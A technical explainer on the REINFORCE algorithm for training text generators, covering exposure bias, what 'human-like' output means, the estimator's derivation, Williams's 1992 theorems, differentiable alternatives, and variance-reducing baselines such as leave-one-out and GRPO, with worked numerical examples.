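# REINFORCE for text generation and the choice of a reward for human-like behaviour

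## Text generators, rewards and three meanings of "human-like"

REINFORCE is an algorithm for training a system that makes random choices when the only feedback is a number grading the outcome. The computer scientist Ronald Williams published it in 1992. It needs samples of the system's behaviour and a score for each one, but not a formula for the score or an example of the right answer. It suits language models because they compose text through a long run of random choices, and people can grade the finished text in many ways, such as comparing it with a reference translation, asking a reader or running a program. The algorithm does not specify how to score the text. Choosing a score is hard when the aim is human-like text, partly because "human-like" has more than one meaning.

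### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by raising e to each number and dividing by the sum of the resulting powers. A program draws one token at random with those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a special token that marks the end. Such models are called autoregressive because each prediction depends on the earlier ones.

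The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule of probability. For a prompt x and a text of tokens w₁ to wₙ,

p(w₁ … wₙ | x) = p(w₁ | x) · p(w₂ | x, w₁) · … · p(wₙ | x, w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

Suppose the model gives "see" a probability of 0.1 as the first word of a message, "you" 0.8 after "see", "soon" 0.25 after "see you", and the end marker 0.5 after that. The message "see you soon" then has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.01.

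A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The program divides the model's raw numbers by the temperature before applying the softmax. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent at temperature 1, the first rises to about 91 per cent at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 52 per cent at temperature 2. In the limit of zero temperature, the program always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Beam search is a related method that keeps several candidate texts and extends the most probable ones.

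### Learning from human text

Developers usually train such a model by maximum likelihood. The training program takes a human-written text, computes the probability the model gives each token based on the human-written tokens before it, and adjusts the parameters to raise the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Developers first do this on a vast body of text. Supervised fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as replies in conversation.

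The aim of this procedure is easiest to state using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The KL divergence of P from Q, written KL(P‖Q), is the average of log(P/Q) over texts drawn from P, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. The forward KL takes people's distribution as P and the model's as Q, so it averages over human text, while the reverse KL swaps the two and averages over the model's own text. Suppose half of all people answer "How are you?" with "fine" and half with "tired", while a model answers "fine" 90 per cent of the time and "tired" 10 per cent. The forward KL is then 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and the reverse KL is about 0.37.

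*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL. A model that reached the minimum of zero would therefore write exactly as people write. No actual model reaches it, so the important question is how a model falls short.

### Exposure bias

During maximum-likelihood training, the model only continues human text, but when it generates text, it continues its own output. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch exposure bias. They argued that errors would accumulate, because one odd word makes the context unfamiliar, which makes the next prediction worse, and so on.

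*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed an early remedy. At each token, the training program randomly gives the model either the true previous token or one the model generated, and it chooses the model's own tokens increasingly often as training goes on. On image captions this raised BLEU, a score that counts short word sequences shared with reference texts, from 28.8 to 30.6. Using the model's own tokens from the start gave 11.2. Ranzato and colleagues criticised the method because the target stays fixed whatever the model has written. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", training pushes it to write "walk" again.

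Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that exposure bias matters less than its discoverers supposed. They had a model continue Wikipedia articles after a stretch of human text and after a stretch of its own text. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations should have been much better after human text. Human raters scored their quality only about 1 per cent higher, and their consistency with the context about 3 per cent higher. Neither gap grew clearly as the stretch lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. When the experimenters shuffled the words of the context, the model recovered over the following tokens.

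Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion. If a model makes an average error of ε per token on human-written contexts, its total error over T tokens of its own writing lies between Tε (no compounding) and T²ε (the worst case). They measured this total for the smallest GPT-2 model on texts of up to 512 tokens and found that it grew at close to the worst-case rate. Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model's fit to human text, tracked the error per token almost perfectly but the accumulated error poorly.

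The two results conflict less than they seem to. Arora and colleagues looked at much longer texts, and their figures depend heavily on how the program picks tokens. With the same trained model, the error in excess of Tε was 61 per cent with greedy decoding, 39 per cent with sampling at temperature 1 and 25 per cent with sampling at temperature 1.2. He and colleagues used sampling. There is also some reason to discount the measurement by Arora and colleagues, because their stand-in for human writing was another GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, and nobody knows how accurate that model is on text that no longer resembles human writing.

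In theory, whether errors compound can depend on whether the family of models being trained contains the true distribution. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that if it does, maximum likelihood approaches that distribution at a rate that does not worsen with the length of the text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that otherwise, next-token training can return a model whose error grows with length, even though the family includes a better one. No loss that is a sum of per-token terms can avoid this in general.

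The effect does appear in small models trained to imitate large ones, a clear case of a model family too limited to match its target. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports that a small image-and-text model drifts further from its teacher on its own text than on reference text, and that the gap widens as the text gets longer. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports that such students accumulate errors when they reason from their own earlier steps.

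Large current models have a version of the problem too. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running sum, one word per turn. The more wrong answers they inserted into the record of earlier turns, the worse the models did at turn 100, and models with over 200 billion parameters were still susceptible. The step has to be hard enough to cause this decline. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that accuracy held steady for models from the same family on a counter that only goes up by one.

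Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before each answer did not show the effect at all. The reinforcement learning may explain this, but Sinha and colleagues give a second possible reason, that these models work out each turn afresh without their earlier reasoning in view. Deleting the history helped ordinary models as well. The experiment does not settle which explanation is right.

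### Why a score of the finished text needs a different method

Ranzato and colleagues' second objection to maximum likelihood is that the training loss is computed word by word, while people who use a translation or a summary care about the whole text. This objection does not depend on exposure bias. One remedy is to train directly on a score for the whole text.

Reinforcement learning has a vocabulary for this. The language model is the policy: a probability distribution over what it may write, given the prompt. Each choice of a token is an action. The reward R is the number that someone or something assigns to the finished text, and training tries to raise the expected reward, the average of R over everything the model might write, weighted by how likely the model is to write it:

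J(θ) = Σ p(text | prompt; θ) · R(text),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Nobody can compute this sum. With a vocabulary of ten thousand words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, Ranzato and colleagues' rough figures, it has between 10⁴⁰ and 10¹²⁰ terms.

Backpropagation, the ordinary way of training a neural network, does not help either. It works backwards from the final number through each step of the computation, calculating how much that step's output changes when its input changes slightly. This fails when a step draws a token at random. Suppose a model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.6 and "no" otherwise. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "yes" if it falls below 0.6. If the draw is 0.35, raising the probability to 0.601 still gives "yes", so the reward does not change and the gradient is zero. The answer changes only when the probability crosses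 the drawn number, and there it jumps. Maximum likelihood avoids this problem because the tokens come from human text and the program draws none. Many rewards also cannot be differentiated themselves. BLEU counts matches, which is not a smooth operation, and a reader's rating has no formula to differentiate.

If "yes" earns 1 and "no" earns 0, a single draw earns either 0 or 1, but the expected reward is the probability of "yes" and rises smoothly with it. REINFORCE estimates the slope of the expected reward from sampled texts and their rewards, without differentiating the reward itself.

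### Three targets

REINFORCE works with any reward, but which reward yields human-like text depends on what "human-like" means. The term has at least three meanings. It can mean that a reader takes a single text for the work of a person. It can mean that the model's texts, taken together, vary as people's texts do, with the same proportions of short and long, blunt and polite, and common and rare texts. It can also mean that the model correctly predicts what a particular person would say in a particular situation.

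Consider a manager who messages each of her staff to ask, "Can you cover Saturday?" Usually 60% agree, and the rest decline or ask about the pay. One model answers every such message with "Sure, what time?" Any reader would take that for a person's reply, but the model misrepresents the staff because it never predicts a refusal. A second model matches the proportions in which the staff give each reply. But it still predicts that Dana will agree 60% of the time, although she has a son who plays football on Saturdays and has never said yes. To meet the last target, matching the individual, a model has to use what is known about Dana.

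A model that makes the most accurate guess about each person can still get the distribution of answers wrong. Suppose it knows nothing that tells one employee from another. Its most accurate single guess is "yes" every time, which is right in 60 per cent of cases but portrays a staff that always agrees. Accurate prediction ensures the right distribution only if the model has to give the right probabilities for each person and situation instead of a best guess, because those probabilities, taken together, also match the staff as a whole.

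A model that matches the human distribution also produces good single texts. Rohatgi and colleagues state that, on any score between 0 and 1, the model's average falls below the human average by no more than the Hellinger distance between the two distributions. But a model can produce good single texts without matching the human distribution, like the model that always says "Sure, what time?"

The targets also require different evidence. A reader can judge a single text by reading it, but variety is visible only across many texts. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, the human continuations used 28,739 distinct tokens, while GPT-2's used 23,729 when sampled at temperature 1 and 7,833 under greedy decoding. Even a large sample of human text leaves out good sentences. Schmidt (2019) observes in *Generalization in Generation* that assigning probability to a perfectly good sentence missing from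 the test set lowers a model's test likelihood exactly as much as assigning it to a malformed one. There is even less data for predicting a particular person's reply, since there is usually just one real reply to compare with.

### From 1992 to user simulators

Williams developed REINFORCE for neural networks in general. In 2015 Ranzato and colleagues used it to train models for translation, summarisation and image captioning, with BLEU and a similar overlap score as rewards. From 2019 researchers trained language models on people's preferences. Raters compared pairs of texts, and a second network trained on their choices supplied the reward. By 2025 reinforcement learning had become central to training reasoning models, where the reward is often a check that the final answer to a problem is correct. In 2025 and 2026 researchers also applied these methods to user simulators, which aim to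 write what a human user would write in a conversation rather than to give a correct answer.

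## The REINFORCE estimator, step by step

### From a sum over texts to an average over samples

To raise the expected reward J as fast as possible, a training program has to move the model's parameters along the gradient of J, written ∇J, which lists the slope of J with respect to each parameter. With y for a text and p(y) for its probability after some fixed prompt, J = Σ p(y) · R(y). Changing the parameters changes how likely each text is, but the reward for that text stays the same (unless the reward is itself computed from the model's parameters, which adds a second term). So

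∇J = Σ ∇p(y) · R(y).

This sum is as long as the first one. Sampling could replace it if every term had the form "probability of y times something", because the average of that something over sampled texts would estimate the whole sum. The derivative of a logarithm provides this form. Since ∇log p(y) = ∇p(y) / p(y), it follows that ∇p(y) = p(y) · ∇log p(y), and therefore

∇J = Σ p(y) · R(y) · ∇log p(y).

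The right-hand side is the average of R(y) · ∇log p(y) over texts that the model writes. A program can draw one text, score it and multiply the score by ∇log p(y). This product is an unbiased estimate of the gradient ∇J. One estimate may be far off, but the average over many draws approaches ∇J. The derivation needs only one identity, which Davis and Recht (2025) call trivial in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

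∇log p(y) is the log-probability gradient, the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled text more probable. The reward scales the step in that direction, and a negative reward reverses it. The logarithm corrects for how often each text is sampled. Suppose a small change to a parameter raises the probability of a rare text from 0.010 to 0.011. The program samples that text only about once in a hundred draws, but ∇log p measures the relative change of 10 per cent, which compensates for the rarity.

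The reward enters the formula only as a number, so the estimator does not require its gradient, as *NFT* (2025) points out. Only the model's probabilities have to be differentiable, and they are for a neural network with a softmax output.

### A two-token example

Suppose a model writes texts of two tokens. Each token is "a" with probability p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and "b" otherwise, and θ is the only parameter. The text "aa" earns a reward of 1 and every other text earns 0. The expected reward is p². The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the true gradient is 2p · p(1 − p). At θ = 0, where p = 0.5, it is 0.25.

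To get the same number from samples, the program needs the slope of each token's log-probability, which is 1 − p = 0.5 for "a" and −p = −0.5 for "b". It then adds the two tokens' slopes.

| Text | Probability | Log-probability gradient | Reward | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ab | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ba | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bb | 0.25 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 1 for a quarter of draws and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.25, the correct value. With a learning rate of 0.1, drawing "aa" moves θ from 0 to 0.1, which raises the probability of "aa" from 0.25 to about 0.276. Any other draw leaves θ unchanged.

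### The 1992 rule and what Williams proved

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, stated the rule for neural networks whose units choose their outputs at random. After each trial, every parameter w changes by

Δw = α · (r − b) · e.

Here r is the reward and α is a nonnegative learning rate. The baseline b can reduce the noise of the updates, and it is zero in the two-token example. The last factor, e, which Williams called the characteristic eligibility, is the slope of the log-probability of the unit's output with respect to w. REINFORCE stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", which describes this formula.

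For a unit that outputs y = 1 with a sigmoid probability p and y = 0 otherwise, the eligibility of a weight is (y − p) times the input on that weight. The values of 0.5 and −0.5 in the example come from this formula, with "a" as 1, "b" as 0 and an input of 1. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, prove directly that (y − p) times the loss is an unbiased gradient estimate for such a unit, and note that this estimator is a special case of REINFORCE.

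Williams proves in Theorem 1 that the average update for each parameter equals α times the slope of the expected reward. The inner product of the average update and the gradient is therefore a sum of terms of the form α · slope², none of which can be negative, so the average update never points against the gradient. If every α is positive, the inner product is zero only where the gradient is zero. If all parameters share the same α, the average update is α∇J.

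A single update can still point the wrong way. Suppose the reward is 2 for "aa" and 1 for every other text. The true gradient is still 0.25, but the estimate is now 2 for "aa", 0 for the mixed texts and −1 for "bb". In a quarter of cases, the update makes "a" less likely, even though making it more likely would raise the expected reward.

Theorem 1 also does not establish where a long series of updates ends up, which Williams called a major limitation of his analysis. He warned that the algorithm need not reach a local maximum of the expected reward. The case he understood best was a single unit choosing between two actions without a baseline. Such a unit eventually settles permanently on one action, and there is always some chance that it is the worse one, even though the average update favours the better one at every step.

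A small example shows how this can happen. Let p be the probability of the better action, starting at 0.5, and let each trial change it by α · r · (y − p), where y is 1 if the better action is drawn and 0 if the worse one is. The better action earns 1, the worse earns 0.5, and α is 0.2. Because the worse action's reward is also positive, each draw of it multiplies p by 0.9, which makes the better action less likely on the next trial. The chance that the unit never draws the better action is about 0.3 per cent.

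Williams conjectured that REINFORCE algorithms in general mostly reach a local maximum, but with some probability, usually small, get stuck at another point where the output no longer varies. In the two-action case, a suitable baseline prevents them from getting stuck.

The rest of what he knew in 1992 came from simulations. REINFORCE was generally very slow even when it succeeded, and networks tended to settle at local optima. Adding an entropy term to the reward, which encourages varied output, helped certain networks on some tasks. The problems were much simpler than writing, but finding a solution still often took careful selection of the reward function, because some of the obvious choices had severe false maxima.

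### One reward at the end of the text

In the basic rule, each output earns its own reward at once. A text generator makes many choices before anyone can score the result. Williams covered this case with an episodic version of the algorithm, in which a network runs for k steps and receives one reward at the end:

Δw = α · (r − b) · Σ e(t), summed over t = 1 to k.

The program needs to keep only one running total per parameter. It adds each step's eligibility to the total as the network runs, then multiplies the total by the reward when the reward arrives.

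Theorem 2 gives this version the same guarantee as Theorem 1. Williams proved it by imagining a separate copy of the network for each step. The copies form one large network without loops, so Theorem 1 applies to it. Each original weight has k copies, and the slope with respect to the original weight is the sum of the slopes with respect to its copies.

In text generation, a step is a token and k is the length of the text. Williams allowed the network's input to change at every step, so it can include the tokens already written. Taking logarithms turns the chain rule's product of token probabilities into a sum:

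∇log p(y) = Σ ∇log p(wₜ | prompt, w₁ … wₜ₋₁).

Each term on the right is the eligibility at one step. The episodic rule with a zero baseline is therefore the estimator R(y) · ∇log p(y) multiplied by a learning rate.

### One action or many

Researchers describe this setting in two ways. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) treats each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and every reward is zero until the last token. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argue in *Back to Basics* (2024) for treating the whole text as a single action, because a partial text earns no reward of its own. The problem then becomes a contextual bandit, in which the model is given one situation (the prompt), makes one choice (the text) and receives one reward.

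With a single reward at the end, both descriptions give the same gradient. In the token-level version, the program multiplies each token's log-probability gradient by its return, the sum of all rewards from that token onwards. Every reward except the last is zero, so the return is R at every position. The estimate is

R · ∇log p(w₁ | …) + … + R · ∇log p(wₙ | …) = R · ∇log p(y),

which is what the single-action version gives. The two agree for every sampled text, and not only on average. In the two-token example, the text "aa" contributes 0.5 for each token, or 1 in all, under either description.

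The match depends on the discount factor, a number by which many reinforcement-learning algorithms multiply a reward for each step of delay. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that programs for language models usually set it to 1, so that every token counts as part of one action. At 0.99, the first token of a 500-token text would receive less than 1 per cent of the reward that the last one receives. The descriptions also stop matching when tokens earn rewards of their own, or when a second network estimates how promising a partial text is. Ahmadian and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences did as well without such modelling of partial texts.

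### The training loop

Davis and Recht reduce reinforcement learning for language models to a short procedure:

1. Pick a prompt x from a collection.
2. Sample M texts y₁ to y_M from the current model.
3. Score each text and turn its score into a weight Zᵢ. In plain REINFORCE, the weight is the reward.
4. Update the parameters: θ ← θ + η · (1/M) · Σ Zᵢ · ∇log p(yᵢ | x), where η is the learning rate.
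5. Return to step 1 with the updated model.

In the fourth step, the program computes the loss −(1/M) · Σ Zᵢ · log p(yᵢ | x), treating the weights Zᵢ as constants, and uses standard backpropagation to find the gradient. Williams showed that this works when the only randomness is in the final choice of output and everything before it is deterministic, as in a language model. Training uses only the gradient of this loss, so the loss value itself means little.

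The average update equals the true gradient only under certain conditions, which *GradAlign* (2026) lists for rewards of 0 or 1. The samples must come from the current model, not an earlier version. The program must not rescale the weights by their spread, clip large updates, or add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Many practical systems break one or more of these conditions, usually for speed or stability.

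The weights also determine what the training maximises. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, plain REINFORCE raises the probability of a correct answer, averaged over prompts. A common alternative discards the wrong answers and fine-tunes on the correct ones, dividing by the number of correct answers instead of by M. Davis and Recht show that this approximately maximises the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer. Taking the logarithm divides each prompt's gradient by that probability. The gradient is therefore multiplied by 10 for a prompt the model gets right 10 per cent of the time, but only by about 1.1 for one it gets right 90 per cent of the time. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this or any other rescaling to the plain probability.

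### Supervised fine-tuning as a special case

Step 4 is almost the same as the supervised fine-tuning update. For a human-written text y*, supervised fine-tuning moves the parameters along ∇log p(y* | x). REINFORCE uses the same gradient for a text the model wrote and multiplies it by the text's reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats supervised fine-tuning as the case in which every reward is +1 and the texts come from a fixed source independent of the model. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) notes that supervised fine-tuning gives every token of the example text full credit.

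Setting every weight to 1 works only because people wrote the texts, so the model can learn from which texts they chose to write. If the model trained on its own samples with a weight of 1, the average update would be Σ p(y) · ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y). The probabilities always add up to 1, so this sum is zero. In the two-token example, the four log-probability gradients are 1, 0, 0 and −1, which cancel. When the model trains on its own texts, it therefore learns only from differences in reward.

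Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite supervised fine-tuning as an average over the model's own samples, which are also the text REINFORCE uses. The weight on each sample then changes from 1 to a reward divided by the probability the model gives the text. The reward is 1 if the sample matches the human text exactly and 0 otherwise. A human reply with a probability of 0.001 therefore gets a weight of 1,000 on the rare occasions when the model produces it.

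Wu and colleagues blame this division for unstable training and poor generalisation. They cancel it by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's probability. They tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9 per cent before training to 18.0 per cent with standard fine-tuning and 31.6 per cent with the modified loss.

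For human-like text, however, the division is useful because it trains the model to give each answer as often as people do. The manager's staff agree to cover Saturday 60 per cent of the time. If a model answers "yes" with probability q and "no" otherwise, standard fine-tuning maximises 0.6 · log q + 0.4 · log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.6, the true proportion. Without the division, training maximises 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, so the model learns to say "yes" every time. That may be harmless in mathematics, where one correct solution is enough, but a model of the staff should also say "no" 40 per cent of the time.

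### Differentiable substitutes for a discrete choice

REINFORCE never differentiates the reward, so it doesn't use the reward's slope even when there is one. Other methods can send a gradient back through the random choice when the outcome can be written as a differentiable function of the parameters and some separate noise. Williams gave the example of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, where one draws z from a standard normal distribution and outputs μ + σz. Sampling a token can't be written this way, because the choice jumps from one token to another as the parameters change.

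Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, smooth out the jump. They begin with an exact way of drawing a token: add a random number gᵢ to each token's log-probability and take the token with the largest total. The noise is gᵢ = −log(−log u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then replace "take the largest" with a softmax at temperature τ:

yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

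The result is a blend of tokens. If "a" and "b" are equally likely and their noise values are 0.5 and 0, the blend is 62 per cent "a" at a temperature of τ = 1 and 99 per cent "a" at τ = 0.1. Lower temperatures bring the blend closer to a real token but make the gradients noisier.

With the straight-through estimator, the program computes the reward from the real token, but on the backward pass it replaces the token's missing slope with the slope of the token's probability. Jang and colleagues also combine the two ideas by using a real token on the forward pass and the slope of the blend on the backward pass.

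All these methods need a differentiable reward, and Gumbel-softmax also needs one that can score a blend of tokens. A human reader can't rate a word that is 62 per cent "see" and 38 per cent "hear". Even with a suitable formula, the gradient depends on reward values for inputs that are not real texts. In the two-token example, let v₁ and v₂ be the amount of "a" in each position. The formulas v₁ · v₂ and v₁³ · v₂³ both give the right reward for all four texts, but the straight-through estimate averages 0.25 with the first, which is correct, and 0.375 with the second. Gumbel-softmax at τ = 1 averages about 0.17 with the first. REINFORCE averages 0.25 with either, because it uses only the rewards of real texts.

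In return, the substitutes are less noisy, and they can do much better where the objective is smooth. Jang and colleagues trained a network to fill in the lower half of a handwritten digit through two layers of 20 internal choices, each among ten options. The test loss was 73.1 with REINFORCE, 61.8 with the straight-through estimator and 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax. Bias is not always harmful. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that biased straight-through gradients worked well for fitting simulations of random reactions. But bias sometimes does harm. *MuProp* (2015) proposes an unbiased estimator that also uses backpropagation, and reports that this estimator clearly beat straight-through on certain tasks.

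Some work on language models also uses blends. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) trains models that reason in blends of tokens instead of words, and uses Gumbel noise because it keeps the blends close to real tokens.

A reward computed by another language model has a usable slope, and Renard, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training*, use it while still working with real text. Their program samples texts as usual and uses the slope to estimate which single-token changes would raise the reward. It then computes the exact reward for the most promising changed texts and replaces the original with the best one if that scores higher. The update is much like the one in REINFORCE, but it is biased because the replacements are not samples from the policy.

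## Variance and the baselines that reduce it

### Where the noise comes from

REINFORCE gives the right gradient on average, but each training step uses only a few texts. In the two-token example, the true gradient is 0.25, while the estimate from a single text is either 0 or 1. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the true value, is 0.25 · 0.75² + 0.75 · 0.25² = 0.1875. Averaging M independent estimates divides the variance by M, so halving the typical error takes four times as many texts.

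A batch usually holds several texts for each of several prompts. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give the variance for N prompts with G texts each as

H/(NG) + (G − 1)C/(NG),

where H is the variance of a single-text estimate and C is the covariance between the estimates from two texts for the same prompt. As G grows, the total approaches C/N. Extra texts per prompt therefore can't remove the noise that comes from the choice of prompts.

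Variance also grows with the length of the texts. Suppose a model writes T independent tokens, each "a" or "b" with probability 0.5, and every text earns the same reward c, so there is nothing to learn. Each token's log-probability slope is 0.5 or −0.5, with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.25. The gradient estimate is c times the sum of these slopes. Because the tokens are independent, the variances of their slopes add up, and the estimate has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.25 · c² · T. With a reward of 10 and 100 tokens, the variance is 2,500, and a typical estimate is about 50 in size, with a random sign.

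In a real model, each token depends on the earlier ones, but the variance still grows with length. Given the text so far, the gradient of the next token's log-probability averages zero, so the cross terms between positions vanish. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) uses this fact to bound the variance in terms of text length. Dividing the estimate by a fixed length doesn't help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

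A large offset shared by all rewards adds only noise to the gradient estimate. If we add 10 to every reward in the two-token example, the gradient stays at 0.25, but "aa" now gives an estimate of 11 and "bb" gives −10. The variance rises from 0.1875 to about 55. Reducing the typical error to the size of the gradient takes 3 texts with the original rewards and about 880 with the shifted ones.

Noise slows training because it forces smaller steps. Huang and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the loss to derive a learning rate equal to the noiseless rate times s/(1 + s), where s is the squared gradient divided by the variance of the estimate. For a single text, this learning rate is 25 per cent of the noiseless rate with the original rewards and about 0.1 per cent with the shifted ones.

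### Subtracting a baseline

The usual remedy is the baseline b in Williams's rule, which replaces the reward R with the advantage R − b. The average stays the same because the log-probability gradients of the model's own texts cancel out, just as they do when every text has a weight of 1:

Σ p(y) · b · ∇log p(y) = b · Σ ∇p(y) = b · ∇1 = 0.

The proof takes b out of the sum, which is only valid if b doesn't depend on the sampled text y. The baseline can depend on the prompt, the model's parameters or other sampled texts. If b were the reward of y itself, every advantage would be zero and the model would never learn.

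In the two-token example, the estimate becomes 1 − b for "aa", b for "bb" and 0 for the mixed texts. Its average is 0.25 for any b, and its variance is ((1 − b)² + b²)/4 − 0.0625.

| Baseline | Variance |
|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.1875 |
| 0.25 (the mean reward) | 0.09375 |
| 0.5 (the optimum) | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.1875 |

A baseline above 1 is worse than none. The mean reward halves the variance here but isn't the best choice. Setting the derivative of the variance to zero gives the optimal baseline for a prompt:

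b* = E[‖∇log p(y)‖² · R(y)] / E[‖∇log p(y)‖²].

This is an average of the rewards, weighted by each text's squared log-probability gradient. In the example, the squares are 1 for "aa" and "bb" and 0 for the mixed texts, so only "aa" and "bb" count. The average of their rewards, 1 and 0, is 0.5.

*DORA* (2026) rewrites b* as the mean reward plus a correction that depends on how a text's reward varies with the size of its gradient. Computing the correction requires each text's gradient norm, which is generally impractical for text generation. Most methods therefore use an estimate of the mean reward as the baseline, and differ in how they estimate it.

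### Running averages, learned predictors and greedy outputs

The estimate that takes the least compute is the average of all rewards so far, b = (R₁ + … + Rₛ)/s, but it is the same for every prompt. Suppose a model answers one prompt correctly 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, and the running average is 0.5. On the harder prompt, nine texts in ten get an advantage of −0.5, so training pushes down almost everything the model writes. These pushes cancel on average, but over a small number of samples they add the same kind of noise as a common offset. The average also lags behind when the model improves.

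A second network can predict a separate baseline b(x) for each prompt x. Training minimises its squared error, ½(R − b(x))². A bad prediction used only as a baseline adds noise but no bias. The main drawback is having another network to train and store. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training on human preferences, uses such a network, called a critic. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once with PPO: the generator, a copy of the starting model, the reward model and the critic. PPO also replaces part of the observed reward with the critic's predictions to evaluate single tokens, which does add bias.

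*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) replaces the second network with a baseline equal to the reward of the model's own greedy output for the same prompt, b = R(ŷ). Training then favours samples that score higher than the output the model would give in use. This requires one more generation per prompt. The reward was CIDEr, which measures how much a caption's wording overlaps with human captions. Over four training runs, the average CIDEr was 110.4 with plain REINFORCE, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the greedy one. Using either baseline made much more difference than the choice between them.

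The greedy output can score far from the average. In the first pass through the data, the gradients were noisier with the greedy baseline than with the learned one, because most sampled captions scored well below the greedy caption. In the two-token example, which is an extreme case, the greedy output is "aa" when θ is just above 0 and "bb" when it is just below, so the baseline is 1 or 0 respectively. The variance is about 0.1875 in both cases, no lower than without a baseline.

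### Comparing texts written for the same prompt

If the program samples k texts per prompt anyway, the others can supply the baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) gives text i the advantage

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other k − 1 rewards)/(k − 1).

The baseline doesn't contain the text's own reward, so the proof above applies. The cost is the extra generation. The weakness is that an average of a few rewards is itself noisy, as the variance in the two-token example shows:

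| Texts sampled | No baseline | Leave-one-out | True mean as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.094 | 0.125 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.036 | 0.023 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.012 |

Leave-one-out gives higher variance than no baseline when there are only two texts, but it completely removes any offset shared by all the rewards. If every reward rises by 10, the leave-one-out column stays the same, while the variance for four texts without a baseline rises to about 14.

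*A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) compared leave-one-out with the greedy baseline on captioning, sampling five captions per image for both. Leave-one-out had lower gradient variance throughout. It raised CIDEr from 126.6 to 129.6 on a Transformer model, but only from 127.3 to 127.9 on an older architecture, averaged over five runs. Using the reward of just one other sample as the baseline gave a score of 122.1, slightly below the greedy baseline's 122.7.

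Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became popular through the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, also compares texts within a group. It subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation).

In a group of four texts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, leave-one-out gives the first text a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1, and each of the others a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. Under GRPO, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, with the variance computed by dividing by the number of texts, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The advantages are about 1.73 for the first text and −0.58 for each of the others.

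Including the text's own reward in the group mean is harmless, although it seems to break the rule about independence. Subtracting the group mean gives 0.75 and −0.25, which are three quarters of the leave-one-out advantages. In general, the factor is (k − 1)/k for every text. It only changes the step size, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The same is not true of dividing by the standard deviation.

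### Dividing by the standard deviation

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of its rewards in a large group is close to √(p(1 − p)). GRPO divides that prompt's gradient by this standard deviation, which multiplies the gradient by 2 at p = 0.5, about 3.3 at p = 0.1 and about 10 at p = 0.01. Very hard and very easy prompts therefore gain weight relative to the others, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias.

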